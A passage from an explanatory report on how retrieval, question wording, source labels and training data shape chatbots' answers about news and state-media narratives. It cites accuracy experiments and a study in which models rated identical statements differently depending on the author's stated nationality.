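Retrieval also caused most of the remaining errors. The researchers had three language models classify 1,497 wrong answers. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot had either found nothing useful or found a related page with different details. In another 8.2%, it had retrieved the evidence but overridden it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. These shares are approximate, because all three models gave the same classification for only 54.5% of the errors.

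This experiment measures accuracy on the day's news, so a chatbot could score 95% and still favour one government in how it describes events. But it shows how much answers about recent news depend on retrieval, and the same comparison would work for political questions.

The wording of a question can mislead a chatbot even when it has search. In a smaller test, Suzgun and colleagues made subtle changes to real news events, such as attributing a statistic to the wrong organisation. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The chatbots in the NPR test did much better, perhaps because fact-checkers cover false stories like the one about a bombed monastery but not misattributed percentages. A leading question may also produce a leading search query, which returns pages that seem to confirm what the user already believed.

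### The same text under another name

A chatbot usually receives the source of a retrieved page along with its text, and the source can change how it treats the text. Germani and Spitale tested the effect of source labels in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2025. Their preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the details.

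Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, from vaccination to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions. One condition gave no information about the author. In the others, the prompt attributed the same text to a language model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

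Without a label, the models mostly agreed with the statements, with agreement usually above 90%. All four models agreed less when the statements were attributed to a person from China, and agreement fell the most for DeepSeek, the Chinese model. Its average agreement fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international relations. On the same topics, Grok's fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

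DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its generated explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but the score apparently reflected a mismatch between the opinion and its author's nationality rather than distrust of Chinese people. On Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement rose slightly when the author was Chinese. Attributing statements that *support* Beijing's position to Chinese authors could separate the two explanations. Distrust should lower the ratings, while an expectation about what Chinese people believe should leave them unchanged or raise them.

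The experiment shows that a model can judge identical text differently because of a label, so a chatbot might treat the same report differently if it came from Xinhua or Reuters. However, the experiment used no search engine, and the label was a person's nationality, not the name of a news outlet. Treating outlets differently could protect users from state media only if the model recognised the outlets. When FDD gave Claude a list of sources and asked which were state-aligned, Claude missed Press TV, which belongs to the Iranian state.

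### When the same sources are in the training data

Retrieval is easiest to identify as the cause when a claim is newer than the model's training data. If a model finished training in March 2026, it can't have learned a false story in training that first appeared in June. If it repeats the story in response to a neutral question, it almost certainly found the story online. If the question contains the story, the model may have accepted the premise, so it helps to ask both kinds of question, as NPR and NewsGuard did.

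Older claims are harder to trace to either training or search. Russian stories about American biological weapons in Ukraine have circulated for years, so a model could have learned them in training and also found them in a search. Waight and colleagues found that state media are also in Chinese-language training data. A chatbot might give a favourable answer about Xi Jinping in Chinese and cite Xinhua. If it gives the same answer with search turned off, its weights are enough to produce that answer. But the Xinhua page might also be enough, and then changing only the training data would not improve the answer.

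Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories. A chatbot that retrieves a Pravda page and rejects it may be relying on such an article. Two chatbots could therefore give different answers from the same search results, and a test of the finished products would not show whether the better one had a better search engine or better training.

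An experiment could separate the two by giving several models the same pages about an invented event, such as a clash between two real navies, that none of them could have learned about in training. Researchers could then change the order of the pages, replace one side's reports with the other's, or swap the outlets' names while leaving the text alone. If a model's answer changed, the pages or their labels must have caused it. If two models disagreed about the same pages, the cause would be the models or their instructions. This experiment would not test the search index or ranking, so researchers would still need to record which pages each chatbot retrieves when people ask it about real events.
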